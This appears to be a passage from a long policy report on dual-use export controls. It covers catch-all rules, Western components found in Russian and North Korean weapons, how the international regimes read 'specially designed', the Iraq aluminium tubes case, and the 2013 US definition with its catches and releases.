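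The purchases continued. A later United Nations report listed buying high-end foreign commercial products as one of the new trends in North Korean procurement. In 2024, three members of the panel inspected the wreckage of a North Korean missile that had hit Ukraine that January. *A DPRK missile in Ukraine* (2026) reports that they recorded Western components, some recently made and two apparently counterfeit. The counterfeits might mean that the buyers had trouble getting genuine parts, but two examples are too few to tell. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April 2024 after Russia vetoed its renewal, so the UN lost its own specialists for this kind of inspection.

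### Western electronics in Russian weapons

The larger study comes from RUSI, a defence think tank in London. RUSI's *Russian weapons used against Ukraine contain western electronics* (2022) reports that its researchers examined 27 modern Russian military systems in Ukraine and identified at least 450 types of foreign-made electronic component. According to the trade body IOE&IT, around 80 of these types (about 18%) were subject to export controls. Most of the components came from US companies, and only five were British.

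The catch-all should not be blamed for everything, since 18% of the parts were listed. IOE&IT quotes RUSI's finding that much of Russia's procurement involved false end-user certificates, front companies and shipment through third countries. These methods also get around a control list, because a licence depends on what the exporter says about the buyer. But a listed part in a missile does not prove an illegal sale, as it may have been exported before the control existed or under a licence that officials granted in good faith.

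Many of the roughly 370 unlisted types also go into household goods such as microwave ovens, according to RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts, report says* (2022). The control list could probably have been longer. The BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* describes the imported electronics and cameras in Russian drones as high-specification products, many of which should have been under export controls.

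But in Europe, at least, the law already covered unlisted chips for Russian weapons, because the EU has had an arms embargo on Russia since 2014, which brought military uses there under the EU's catch-all. Exporters, though, usually didn't know that their processors were going into cruise missiles, or could plausibly say they didn't. A chip maker sells to a distributor, who may sell to a trader in another country, who sells to somebody else. Whoever finally supplies the missile factory may know what the chips are for but have no legal duty to a European government.

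### Back to a list

After 2022, governments relied less on exporters' suspicions and wrote more lists. The United States, the EU, Japan and the UK drew up the Common High Priority List of goods that Russia's weapons makers need most. By early 2024 it had 50 six-digit customs codes, sorted into tiers. The top tier has four codes for integrated circuits, including processors and memory chips. Lower tiers include other electronics, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools.

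The EU also kept widening its ban on selling "advanced technology" items to Russia. The European Commission says the three sanctions packages of 2024 drew on battlefield information. Component studies like RUSI's had become a source for drafting control lists.

A customs code is even easier to check than a technical threshold, because it is already on the shipping papers. Customs officers abroad can use it even if they have never heard of the manufacturer. In its 2025 notices to exporters, the UK government paired the list with advice on contract clauses that forbid resale to Russia. Companies still have an open-ended duty to be suspicious, but for these goods they now have a list to start from.

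Controls based on customs codes are broad. A code for processors has no performance threshold, so it covers the chip in a washing machine as well as the one in a missile. Governments could accept this for Russia because they wanted to cut off most technology trade with it anyway. Applying the same codes to a major trading partner would stop or delay a vast amount of harmless trade. A list of codes, like any list, can also miss substitutes, which is one reason to keep examining wreckage.

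### Complaints and replies

Catch-alls depend heavily on information that exporters don't have. Governments try to share more of it through notices, published names and services like the British one. That service receives nearly 10,000 enquiries a year, so it reaches many companies, but only those that already have a question. Staffing is also limited. Across the EU, 415 full-time staff administer the dual-use controls, while more than 12,000 exporters use EU general licences, which are only one type of licence. Those staff and their colleagues also ran 154 outreach events and 1,353 audits in 2024. These efforts probably help honest companies notice warning signs they would otherwise miss, but they do much less to stop a buyer with a convincing cover story.

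Practice also varies between EU member states. Czechia issued 48 of the EU's 161 authorisations for unlisted items in 2024, twice as many as France, Italy and the Netherlands together. Germany reported none, although it issued 5,924 ordinary individual licences. Differences in how states classify cases may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it.

Officials have known about this for years. An earlier European Commission report says that the Dual-Use Coordination Group, where the Commission and the member states meet, reviewed national catch-all practice to look for "commonalities". A more concrete remedy is for states to use one another's control lists. A member state can require a licence for an item because another state has listed it, and in July 2026 the Commission published a compilation of the national lists, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use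 control lists* (2026) explains. This helps once somebody has identified the item, but two governments can still judge the same suspicious customer differently.

The burden on honest exporters is hard to measure, because much of it consists of checking customers and turning down sales. Some of it may show up in British licensing figures. Of 15,010 decisions on standard individual licences in 2025, 2,865 (19%) found that the exporter did not need a licence. Not all of these applicants were worried about end use, but a company that is unsure about a vague rule has good reason to apply just in case. On the new licensing system, officials finished only 53% of applications within 20 working days, against a target of 70%. The government admits that its military end-use control is among the more complex rules and says it is looking for ways to improve the guidance.

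Officials can defend the system by noting that they refuse few applications (3.6% in Britain in 2025) and that exporters can appeal. Senior officials not involved in the original decisions heard 91 appeals that year and overturned four refusals. So few reversals could mean that the first decisions were mostly sound, or that exporters struggle to rebut suspicions based on information they can't see. A better defence is the original argument for catch-alls, that requiring licences for all ordinary goods would burden far more sales.

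Finally, a refusal achieves little if a competitor abroad accepts the order. The supplier groups try to prevent this by sharing information about refusals. Under the "no-undercut" rules of the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a member should consult the state that refused an export before approving an essentially identical one. The Wassenaar Arrangement is looser and mainly requires members to report certain such approvals afterwards. EU law requires consultation between member states. The UK, which applies the EU regulation in Northern Ireland, can look up member states' refusals in a secure electronic system and consult the state that refused.

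These rules work best for listed goods. The guidelines of the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group only encourage members to exchange information about catch-all refusals. Two officials can easily recognise the same listed machine tool, but they may disagree about whether two orders for ordinary pumps are "essentially identical". And if the first company declined the order without applying for a licence, its government has no refusal to share.

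Suppliers outside the groups have no such obligations. The widest response so far is the coalition on Russia, whose 39 members have adopted substantially similar controls. It includes the EU states, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but not China, India or Turkey. According to the campaign group B4Ukraine, Reuters reviewed Russian customs records and found that more than 15,000 shipments of Western electronic components arrived between the invasion on 24 February 2022 and the end of May. Many such components were still not subject to export controls. For those that were, Reuters found traders in East Asia and elsewhere willing to ship them, often beyond the manufacturers' control.

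## What does "especially designed" mean in the international regimes?

Even an exporter with no doubts about its buyer must work out whether a design test covers its product. The nuclear trigger list takes the wording of its test from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 5 March 1970 and which nearly every state has joined. Article III.2 covers nuclear material and "equipment or material especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce special fissionable material, which means plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Members may supply these to states without nuclear weapons only if the nuclear material involved comes under international safeguards.

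The treaty doesn't define the phrase. It could cover only a few machines that are useless outside the nuclear industry, or it could also cover much of the pipework of a chemical plant. The words "or prepared" suggest that an ordinary item counts if it has been adapted for nuclear work, but it is unclear how much adaptation is enough.

### Fifteen suppliers write a list

Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen actual or potential suppliers of nuclear equipment met in Vienna to agree on an answer. The group became known as the Zangger Committee, after its chairman, the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. According to documents in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the members wanted a common definition and export conditions that kept competition fair. Otherwise, a supplier with a strict reading would lose orders to a laxer one. The committee's decisions were non-binding, but each member undertook to apply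 them through its own export law. One of the committee's own accounts dates its consensus to 1972 and the other to 1974. The IAEA published the agreed text in September 1974 as *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974), with letters from ten governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union.

The committee answered the question with a list of equipment, the first trigger list. A few entries did not use the treaty's phrase and instead defined reactors by what they could do, graphite by its purity, density and quantity, and heavy water by its intended use in a reactor. Most of the equipment entries repeated the phrase. A pressure vessel, for example, was on the list if it was "especially designed or prepared to contain the core" of a reactor. An exporter could learn from this which kinds of equipment matter, but not what makes a particular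 vessel especially designed. This is a small problem for reactor vessels, since hardly anyone would build one for another purpose.

In 1974 the drafters explained that the entry for uranium enrichment included each major item "especially designed or prepared for the separation process", which is circular. They were more exact about reprocessing, the chemical recovery of plutonium and uranium from used fuel. They considered that only two items of equipment met the description "in the present state of technology": remotely operated machines for chopping up fuel, and tanks shaped so that the dissolved fuel can't start a chain reaction.

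The Zangger Committee later filled in much of the missing detail by adding centrifuge equipment to its list in 1984, gaseous diffusion equipment in 1990 and equipment for several other enrichment methods in 1994. It now has 39 members, and since 2007 it has had a procedure for keeping its list in line with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's. The committee calls itself the "faithful interpreter" of Article III.2 and describes the items on its list as illustrative examples, so the treaty may still cover an item that isn't on the list. Each government also keeps discretion over interpretation, and no court or secretariat settles disagreements between them.

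### The coolant pump

A reactor's primary coolant pump circulates the fluid that carries heat away from the core. The 1974 entry covered only pumps for liquid metal and had no explanatory note. The committee changed the entry significantly in 1994. The current version, in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), also covers pumps for water-cooled reactors and circulators for gas-cooled ones.

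Its note lists features such pumps may have, including inertial mass systems (typically a heavy flywheel that keeps the coolant moving for a while after the power fails) and elaborate seals against leaks. Under the note, the definition also includes pumps certified to the strictest nuclear class of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code, or to an equivalent standard.

So the entry is wider than it was in 1974, but the note leaves less room for argument about what it covers. Nuclear certification is expensive and has little value outside the nuclear industry, so a seller can hardly claim that a certified pump was meant for another use. The lack of a certificate is much weaker evidence that a pump was not meant for a reactor, because the note lists only features that a pump "may" have, and someone building a secret reactor does not have to satisfy an inspector.

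Other notes do narrow their entries. The one on heat exchangers excludes those for a reactor's emergency cooling and other supporting systems. In November 2025 the committee deleted the entry for infrared absorption analysers, which are used in heavy water plants, explaining that the analysers in these plants "are not especially designed or prepared for heavy water production". An item can therefore be a normal part of a listed plant without meeting the test. This is good evidence against the broadest reading of the treaty's phrase, though it doesn't show that an item must have no other use to meet the test.

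### The missile regime's three phrases

In 2012, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) was the only one of the four supplier groups that defined the term, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012), a proposed rule. Under the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), an item is specially designed if its development gave it "unique properties" that set it apart for purposes chosen in advance.

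By itself, that sentence could cover a part with an unusual feature that suits it to missiles, even if the part has other uses. The example after it is much stricter. Equipment is specially designed for use in a missile only "if it has no other function or use". Likewise, a production machine is specially designed to make one type of component only if it cannot make any other type.

Few items would pass such a test, but the annex has two weaker phrases for the rest:

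- "Designed or modified" covers items that development or modification has made fit for a particular application, even if they have others. The annex gives the example of a titanium-coated pump designed for a missile, which can also move corrosive fluids other than propellants.
- "Usable in" and "capable of" cover anything suitable for the purpose, with no need for anyone to have adapted it. Any memory circuit built to military specifications is "capable of" operating in a guidance system.

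This lets the drafters choose how strict to be for each item. The annex covers systems "specially designed" for measuring how strongly an object reflects radar, equipment "designed or modified" for making fibres, and lining material "usable" for rocket motor cases. Exclusive use would be a poor test for the lining, since a bulk material nearly always has other uses. A manufacturer could escape the strict phrase, "specially designed", by finding a second use for the product, perhaps a trivial one, because the definition doesn't specify how substantial the other use has to be.

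### Wassenaar's silence

The Wassenaar Arrangement has no agreed definition of "specially designed", although its munitions list depends heavily on the phrase. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) explains that the list consists largely of broad categories such as vehicles or electronic equipment "specially designed for military use". A licensing officer who receives an application for "triple head panoramic driver displays" has to decide whether the displays belong in one of these categories.

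Members have had trouble agreeing even on simple nouns. The entry on parachutes used both "rangers", an American term, and "paratroopers", a British one, until the members settled on "parachutists" in 2009. Agreement on a phrase about a designer's purpose would presumably be harder, and some governments may not want it. Evans suggests that states may value some of the ambiguity, because very precise public definitions could help a weapons programme. He notes that the other three groups had handbooks to help officials match products to entries, but that only the missile regime's was public. The US government publishes that handbook, and the MTCR does not treat it as an official text.

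European governments have tried to fill the gap with guidance, published by the French Ministry of Armed Forces (2022). The test is whether development gave an item specifications, characteristics, capabilities or functions that distinguish it as suitable for the military purpose in the entry. This resembles the first half of the missile regime's definition without the restrictive example, so a civilian use doesn't automatically take an item off the list. A national authority's existing classification of an item overrides the guidance, so two member states can still reach different answers.

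### One valve, four readings

The texts and the arguments around them contain four readings of "specially designed". The first is exclusive use, which requires that the item have no other function, as in the missile regime's example. The second is main purpose, which depends on what the item is mostly for. US munitions policy partly reflects this reading, since it aims not to control items with mainly civil applications and civil equivalents unless they have significant military value. The third is distinctive properties, the European approach, under which the item must have features that it gained in development and that suit it to the controlled purpose. The fourth is mere suitability, which requires only that the item would work for that purpose.

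Companies have good reason to resist reading "specially designed" as merely "capable of use in" something, and they asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to make clear that it does not mean this. The bureau agreed, and gave the example of general-purpose chips, which are not specially designed for a weapon just because they end up in one. It took this into account in the definition the United States adopted in 2013.

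Imagine a control list entry for "valves specially designed for missiles". A company develops a fuel valve for a missile manufacturer. The valve resists corrosive propellant and has a reinforced body that survives launch vibration. Makers of chemical dosing machines then discover that it lasts longer than their usual valves. The company now sells 200 a year for missiles and 3,000 for dosing machines, which stand still on a factory floor and don't need the reinforcement. A competitor's plainer valve, developed only for dosing machines, would probably survive one short missile flight.

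| Reading | Valve developed for the missile | Valve developed for dosing machines |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | Not controlled, because it has another use | Not controlled |
| Main purpose | Controlled if the original brief decides, not controlled if sales decide | Not controlled |
| Distinctive properties | Controlled, because of the reinforced body | Not controlled |
| Mere suitability | Controlled | Controlled |

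The reinforced valve was arguably controlled under all four readings when it first went on sale. It later fell outside the exclusive use reading, and possibly the main purpose reading, because new customers began buying it, although the valve itself had not changed. A reading that requires only suitability would control the competitor's valve, even though its maker has never dealt with a missile company and may not know that the valve would work in a missile.

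Looking for distinctive properties seems the best compromise here, because it gives a stable answer that an engineer can check by examining the valve body. But it works because the valve in this example has a reinforcement that only the missile needs. If dosing machines also vibrated violently, the reinforcement would be weak evidence of why the valve was made.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

The United States made a mistake of this kind about aluminium tubes before the invasion of Iraq. In 2001 the Iraqi government ordered 60,000 tubes made of a high-strength alloy, 7075-T6, and the authorities in Jordan seized a shipment. The tubes were 81 mm across and 900 mm long, with walls 3.3 mm thick.

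The aluminium tubes Iraq sought met the criteria on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, which covers aluminium alloys capable of a tensile strength of 460 megapascals or more, in tubes over 75 mm in diameter. The tubes were 81 mm in diameter, and their alloy exceeded the strength threshold. UN restrictions on Iraq covered such tubes too. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told the Security Council on 5 February 2003 that Iraq had no business buying them for any purpose, which was reasonable as a point about the controls.

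But the US government wanted to show that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, so it had to show what the tubes were for. CIA analysts inferred, largely from the tubes themselves, that they were for centrifuges. A centrifuge rotor must be made of a strong, light material to withstand the forces of spinning so fast, and the tubes' dimensions resembled a centrifuge design from the 1950s. Iraq had also demanded tight tolerances and paid a high price, which seemed excessive for an ordinary rocket, and it had tried to hide the purchase. In October 2002 most US intelligence agencies endorsed the CIA analysts' view in a joint assessment. Powell told the Council that the tolerances far exceeded American requirements for comparable rockets.

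Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy had disagreed since 2001. They thought the tubes' walls were about three times too thick for a good rotor, and that the tubes were narrower than any rotor they knew of in production use. The tubes were also anodised, which gave them a protective coating that can react badly with uranium gas. They matched much more closely the tubes of an 81 mm artillery rocket that Iraq already made, copied from an Italian model. IAEA inspectors had seen those rocket tubes in 1996, and they had the same alloy, length, diameter and wall thickness. The State Department's intelligence bureau also dissented from the majority view.

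IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq meant the tubes for anything but rockets. He added that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the considerable redesign needed to use them in centrifuges. The inspectors had studied design documents, purchase records and minutes of the committees that worked on the rocket. Engineers had apparently demanded the precision because they were trying to make an inaccurate weapon more consistent.

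The invasion began 13 days later. The Iraq Survey Group concluded in 2004 that the rocket programme was the best explanation for the tubes. The Senate Intelligence Committee reached the same view that year, as did a presidential commission in 2005.

### What properties can prove

The CIA had the tubes' measurements right but overestimated how much they revealed about the tubes' purpose. A property is evidence for one purpose over another only if it is more likely given that purpose. If, for example, nine in ten centrifuge programmes and nine in ten rocket factories would choose a strong aluminium alloy, finding that alloy does not change the odds between centrifuge and rocket. The thick walls and the coating did help to distinguish the two uses, and they were evidence for rockets.

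An item's physical properties are good evidence of what it can do, and of what it can't do without more work. They sometimes also reveal its purpose, most clearly when a feature is expensive and useless for any other purpose. The IAEA text has an example in its entry on zirconium tubes for reactor fuel. Natural zirconium contains some hafnium, which absorbs neutrons and is hard to separate out. Chemical companies use zirconium because it resists corrosion, and they can leave the hafnium in. Reactor designers have to remove most of it, and according to the entry, reactor tubes typically contain less than one part hafnium to 500 parts zirconium. A buyer who insists on that ratio therefore probably wants the tubes for a reactor.

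The aluminium tubes had no feature of this sort that pointed to centrifuges. They would count as specially designed for centrifuges only under the "mere suitability" reading, and only if "suitable" included items that needed substantial reworking. Under the other three readings, they were rocket parts. The strongest evidence for this was the record of how Iraqi engineers had arrived at the specification, which inspectors could read because the Security Council had given them access to Iraq's factories, files and staff. A licensing officer reviewing the same order would normally have had only a drawing, a quantity and the buyer's account of what the tubes were for.

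## How did the United States redefine "specially designed" in 2013?

For decades, American exporters had to apply "specially designed" without an agreed meaning. The phrase appeared throughout the Commerce Department's control list, but the regulations defined it only for missile-related items, using the missile regime's text. For everything else, the nearest thing to a definition was a 2004 court ruling.

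The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013) describes how widely companies' own interpretations of "specially designed" varied. Some firms applied the strict missile definition to everything they made, others only to missile items. Many treated a part as specially designed if they had altered it even slightly to fit a listed product. Others thought a modified part was not controlled as long as it performed like an uncontrolled one. Some applied a government ruling on one part to similar parts across several product lines. Two makers of nearly identical brackets could therefore treat them differently, and the more cautious one might lose orders while it waited for a licence.

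The State Department's munitions list, part of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), instead covered parts "specifically designed or modified" for listed weapons and equipment. Several categories excluded parts "in normal commercial use", but the wording of the exclusion varied by category.

This began to matter more in August 2009, when President Obama ordered a review of export controls. The administration decided that State's list should keep only items that gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage, or that needed such strict control for another reason. Less sensitive military items would move to Commerce's list. Officials expected the change to help American and allied forces work together and to give officials more time to review riskier sales. They also expected it to remove a reason for foreign manufacturers to avoid using American parts.

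Military aircraft, gas turbine engines and their parts moved first, into ten new entries in what Commerce calls the "600 series". State's old wording had covered a huge number of parts without naming them individually. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2012 that listing them would take many years, and that the supplier groups' lists also relied heavily on "specially designed". The 600 series therefore kept open-ended entries for parts, such as 9A610.x, which covers parts "specially designed" for military aircraft without saying which. The regulations call this a "catch-all" paragraph, which is confusing because it tests how a part was designed, unlike the end-use controls in Part 744.

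### Two drafts and their critics

The bureau set nine objectives for a new definition. Exporters, prosecutors and juries should be able to apply it without having to "investigate and divine the intentions of the original designer" or work out which market bought most of the product. It should leave out springs, bolts and rivets, stay consistent with the supplier groups' definitions, and not move lightly controlled items into a stricter category.

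The draft of 15 July 2011 followed the objective about intentions, so its test for parts ignored what the designer had meant a part for. Companies objected that this would control parts designed for both military and civil products, or for no particular product, and that the status of some parts would be undefined until somebody used them. For example, if a company listed an ordinary switch in its catalogue and the first buyer happened to build armoured vehicles, that sale could have made the switch a specially designed vehicle part.

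The next draft, of 19 June 2012, had a clearer "catch and release" structure. Three broad tests caught items, and five exceptions released some of the parts among them. The bureau had found it easier to describe what the phrase should leave out than what it should cover. Two of the exceptions relied on design intent again, despite the objective of not having to guess at it. The bureau answered that nobody would have to investigate a designer's intentions, but a company that already knew them could use them to get a part released.

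The second draft drew 31 comments. Most commenters thought it much better than the first, though many still found it complicated. Some argued that the phrase needed no definition because it already had a natural, easily understood meaning. The bureau replied that the wide range of interpretations in use showed otherwise. Two commenters argued for an exclusive use test, citing minutes from a 1975 meeting of the committee that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War. The bureau dismissed the minutes because the committee had ceased to exist in 1994, and said that an exclusive use test was too narrow to protect national security.

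Other comments led to changes. The draft covered a part if it was "necessary" for a listed product "to function as designed". Commenters asked whether that included anti-lock brakes or airbags modified for a military vehicle. The vehicle would drive without them, but its designers had presumably meant it to have them. The bureau conceded that the wording was ambiguous and replaced it with a broader, simpler test.

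The bureau separately asked whether it could do without "specially designed" by naming the components that mattered. Only four people or organisations answered. Two stressed how difficult this would be. The other two were more hopeful, and one of them made concrete suggestions for information security equipment. The bureau kept the idea as a long-term goal.

Commerce and State published their final rules together on 16 April 2013. From 15 October 2013, Commerce applied its definition to every use of "specially designed" on its control list, although some commenters had wanted a trial limited to the 600 series.

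### The catch

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* contains the definition. Under paragraph (a)(1), an item of any kind is specially designed if its development gave it properties that are "peculiarly responsible" for meeting or exceeding the performance levels, characteristics or functions described in the list entry. "Development" means all the stages before serial production, including design research and prototype testing.

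A note illustrates the test with a garage door opener. One entry on the list covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. A garage door opener sends a coded signal that triggers another device, so a resourceful person might use one as a detonator. It would not meet the test, however, because its range is short and its coding is simpler than such equipment usually needs. A device with a longer range, advanced coding to prevent interference and signals specific to blasting caps would meet it. Under the note, the properties must have a "direct and proximate causal relationship" to the listed function.

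This is close to the European approach of looking for distinctive properties. Other products may share those properties, so the test doesn't require exclusive use, but a product doesn't meet it merely because it would work. For complete products and materials, paragraph (a)(1) is the whole definition, so a machine tool that meets it is specially designed and none of the releases can exempt it.

Paragraph (a)(2) applies only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software. It catches any of these that is "for use in or with" an item described on either department's list, and doesn't require any special property. The bureau said it would catch even a part that seemed insignificant.

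Several commenters wanted to use the "peculiarly responsible" test for parts as well. The bureau refused for two reasons. A simple part can be essential to keeping a sophisticated system in service, so a test based on technical importance would miss it. The test also leaves too much to judgement, and the bureau wanted a rule under which ten people with the same facts would all reach the same answer. One commenter complained that a part could fail (a)(1) and still be caught by (a)(2), but the bureau intended this. It accepted that the two provisions would catch too much and relied on the releases to correct it.

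### The releases

A part that meets either catch is still not specially designed if it meets any of six releases. Several releases refer to the lowest tier of Commerce's list, the entries that Commerce controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, which include some tractors and civil aircraft. State's version of the definition, in the eCFR's *Specially designed*, has the same two catches but only five releases.

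| Commerce release | Condition for releasing a part | Evidence | State's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b)(1) Ruling | A government ruling has classed it as unlisted, or placed it in an entry that doesn't use the phrase | The ruling | A ruling that the part comes under Commerce's regulations |
| (b)(2) Hardware | It is a fastener, washer, spacer, insulator, grommet, bushing, spring, wire or solder | The part itself | The same |
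| (b)(3) Production | It matches a part used in an unlisted or lowest-tier product that is or was in production | Physical comparison, and proof of the other product's status | The other product only has to be off State's list |
| (b)(4) Shared use | The developer knew it would be for listed products and also for unlisted or lowest-tier ones | Documents from the time of development | The developer knew it would be for products on State's list and also for products off it |
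| (b)(5) General purpose | The developer knew of no particular product, or type of product, that it would be for | Documents from the time of development | The same |
| (b)(6) Low-level use | The developer knew it would be for lowest-tier and unlisted products, or only for unlisted ones | Documents from the time of development | None |

The ruling release began when commenters asked what would happen to parts the government had already cleared, and the bureau agreed to let those rulings stand. The bureau also opened the release to new cases, so an exporter who thinks a part is too trivial to control can ask for a review. Commerce, State and Defense must all agree before the part is released.

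The 2012 draft had released "basic hardware" and given examples. The final rule dropped that category because people might read it too broadly, and listed specific items instead. This makes the release very easy to apply, but another part just as ordinary as a washer does not qualify for this release unless it is on the list.

The production release requires two parts to have the same function and performance, and the same or "equivalent" form and fit. Form includes shape and material, while fit is the ability to connect to something else. The draft required identical form and fit. This was commenters' most common complaint about the release, and they wanted minor changes to be allowed. The bureau refused to let exporters judge which changes were minor, since a change that is trivial in one machine may be important in another, but it did allow changes of form made solely so that the part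 fits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) gives the example of a fuel pump from a civil aircraft in the lowest tier. If a company reshapes the pump to fit into a military aircraft and changes nothing else, the two pumps are equivalent. If it also uses stronger materials so the pump can work at a higher pressure, the two pumps are no longer equivalent.

The developer's intent is irrelevant to this release. The bureau reasoned that once an ordinary product on the market contains the part, the part has moved into wider commercial use. A planned civil product doesn't count until it reaches production. A product still counts as in production after improvements in reliability or cost, but a new version with different basic performance is "in development" until it enters production itself.

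The shared-use, general-purpose and low-level releases depend instead on what the developer knew when developing the part. To use any of them, the exporter must have documents from that time that, read as a whole, prove what the developer knew. These may include early design papers, marketing plans, statements in patent applications or contracts. It makes no difference who bought the part first or which market it now mostly sells in.

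The 2012 draft required only a "reasonable expectation" of civil use. The final rule requires "knowledge", which, as in the catch-all controls, includes awareness of a high probability. In a catch-all case, a prosecutor tries to prove that the exporter knew something, whereas here the exporter wants to prove that the developer knew about civil uses. The change makes it harder to get a part released by writing in a marketing plan that it might be sold to airlines one day, since a vague hope would probably not be enough.

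State's definition differs from Commerce's mainly in which items count for the shared-use release. For example, a pump developed for both a fighter on State's list and a military transport aircraft on Commerce's qualifies for State's release, because the transport is not on State's list. The pump then comes under Commerce's definition, which has no release for it because neither aircraft is unlisted or in the lowest tier, so it is specially designed under entry 9A610.x. An exporter may have to test an item against "specially designed" three times, once for State's list, once for the 600 series and once for the rest of Commerce's list. The bureau's FAQs call this a "cascading review".

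### A bolt, a bracket and a cooling fan

Suppose that a military transport aircraft is on Commerce's list, and a company makes three parts for it.

A titanium bolt of unusual length that fits only one aircraft is, in ordinary English, specially designed for that aircraft. Paragraph (a)(2) catches the bolt, but the hardware release then excludes it because it is a fastener, whatever its material or purpose. The exporter can save time by checking that release first and stopping there.

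The bracket holds a cable in place. Paragraph (a)(2) catches it too, and brackets are not among the named hardware. But the company planned from the start to sell the same bracket for a new civil airliner in the lowest tier. If the company has a contract and a design brief that name both aircraft, it can use the shared-use release immediately. If it kept no records, the bracket is specially designed until the airliner enters production with the bracket in it, at which point the production release applies.

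The two brackets are still equivalent if the company only moves the military bracket's screw holes to fit the transport aircraft's frame. If it switches to a stronger alloy so that the military bracket can carry more weight, they are not equivalent, and the production release doesn't apply.

The company developed the cooling fan in the 1990s for the transport aircraft alone. The company's files show this, so it can't use any of the releases based on what the developer knew. Years later, a manufacturer starts fitting the same fan in its fire engines, which are unlisted, so the fan now meets the production release. It will still meet that release if the fire engine is discontinued, because the rule covers products that are or were in production. In the bureau's own example, which is very similar, a radiator designed for military vehicles in the 1980s became cheap enough to use in a fire engine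 that went into production in 2010.

So a part with a purely military origin can be released from control, while a bracket that its maker always intended for civil use stays controlled because the maker has no documents to show it. The rule makes more sense as a test of what officials can verify than as a way to find out what a part was really designed for. An official can check whether a part is in a fire engine, but has no good way to check a company's recollection of its plans.

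### How well it works

The definition replaced a vague phrase with a series of yes-or-no questions, and the bureau built an online decision tool around them. Exporters would very probably agree about the bolt, but they might disagree on whether a box of old design papers, read as a whole, proves that the developer knew about civil uses. The FAQs run to 30 questions, which suggests that the sequence takes some learning. One of the answers explains that a "no" under State's definition doesn't settle the matter under Commerce's.

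Commenters worried particularly about old parts, since nobody may remember why a company developed a component decades ago. A reseller or laboratory that didn't develop the part has to get the records from whoever did, or find another reliable source. The bureau answered that a part made for ordinary products will usually have ended up in one, so the production release covers it. That answer works well for a common component with a long sales history, but it helps less with a new part or one whose civil version never reached production.

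The bureau hoped that the document requirement would lead companies to keep design records for the life of a product. This is a benefit, because such records are the best evidence in a design test, as the Iraqi rocket files were. But the requirement favours companies with lawyers who know what to keep over small workshops, which may design a part with equally innocent intentions and throw away the drawings.

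The bureau admitted that the new definition might increase the number of items treated as specially designed, even though one of its objectives had been to avoid moving items into stricter categories. It also acknowledged that many people would see the definition as a more aggressive stance. It argued that any increase would mostly affect companies that had been misreading the phrase. That argument is somewhat awkward because the bureau had left the phrase undefined for so long. However, a company with an earlier ruling in its favour could keep that ruling.

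In June 2012 the bureau estimated that the transfers from State's list might bring it 30,000 more licence applications a year, almost double its earlier estimate of 16,000. At 17 minutes each, the applications would take exporters 8,500 hours a year to complete. These figures don't measure the total burden of the reform, because many of the same exports would otherwise have needed a licence from State.

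The new definition probably had a larger effect on which exports the list leaves to other controls. A part's status now depends on how it was developed and which products contain it, regardless of who buys it. The cooling fan is therefore no longer specially designed, even when the company ships it to a foreign air force as a spare for the transport aircraft. If that sale is dangerous, the government has to rely on an embargo or on the end-use and end-user controls in Part 744. It also has to rely on these measures for certain minor military parts that the 600 series names in separate ".y" paragraphs, because those parts stay in the lowest tier even if they are specially designed for a weapon.

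Some commenters wanted to go further and have only embargoes and end-use controls apply to the unnamed parts. The bureau kept national security and regional stability controls on most of them. That was a sensible precaution because exporters often know little about the final user. The reform was only part of this shift, since State's old rules already exempted many parts in normal commercial use. The production release applied that idea more consistently and to a much longer list.

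### Changes since 2013

Both definitions were still in force in August 2026, with the same catches and releases. The State Department has changed its munitions list many times, but the list is separate from the definition. The department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a final rule from August 2025, added and removed items by amending Parts 121 and 126 of the regulations, while the definition is in Part 120. In July 2026 the State Department (2026) issued a rule removing silencers for semi-automatic and non-automatic firearms from the list from 20 November.

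The State Department has also tried to use the phrase less. In October 2024 its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)*, a proposal on missiles and spacecraft, included a section on removing "specially designed" as a criterion. But in August 2026 the State Department (2026) kept the phrase in the entry for electronic systems "specially designed for intelligence purposes", including in a revised version of the entry that takes effect in August 2028.

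Another rule from August 2026 shows how far the catch can reach. It concerned aircraft modified to carry certain equipment. The State Department reasoned that the modifications were properties "peculiarly responsible" for incorporating the equipment, so the aircraft met the definition even with the equipment removed. This made some of them harder to operate and maintain. State narrowed the list entry without changing the definition, and added two activities to those that don't count as exports.

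A broader proposal, "Review of the U.S. Munitions List and Related Definitions and License Exemptions", followed in the autumn. According to PRIA's *State Dept Seeks Comments on Secret Defense Export Form*, it would clarify the list, remove some items and create new ways to export without a licence. The comment period ran until 30 November 2026. The "related definitions" could include "specially designed", although PRIA's summary doesn't mention a change to that term. The 2013 text applies unless State adopts a final rule that replaces it.

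The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026) reported on 3 December that the State Department was pushing to exempt less sensitive defence items from case-by-case controls. Such an exemption could matter to exporters as much as a new definition, because a company would no longer need separate approval for each sale of a qualifying part, even if the part was still specially designed for a weapon.

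## Is "specially designed" clear enough to enforce in court?

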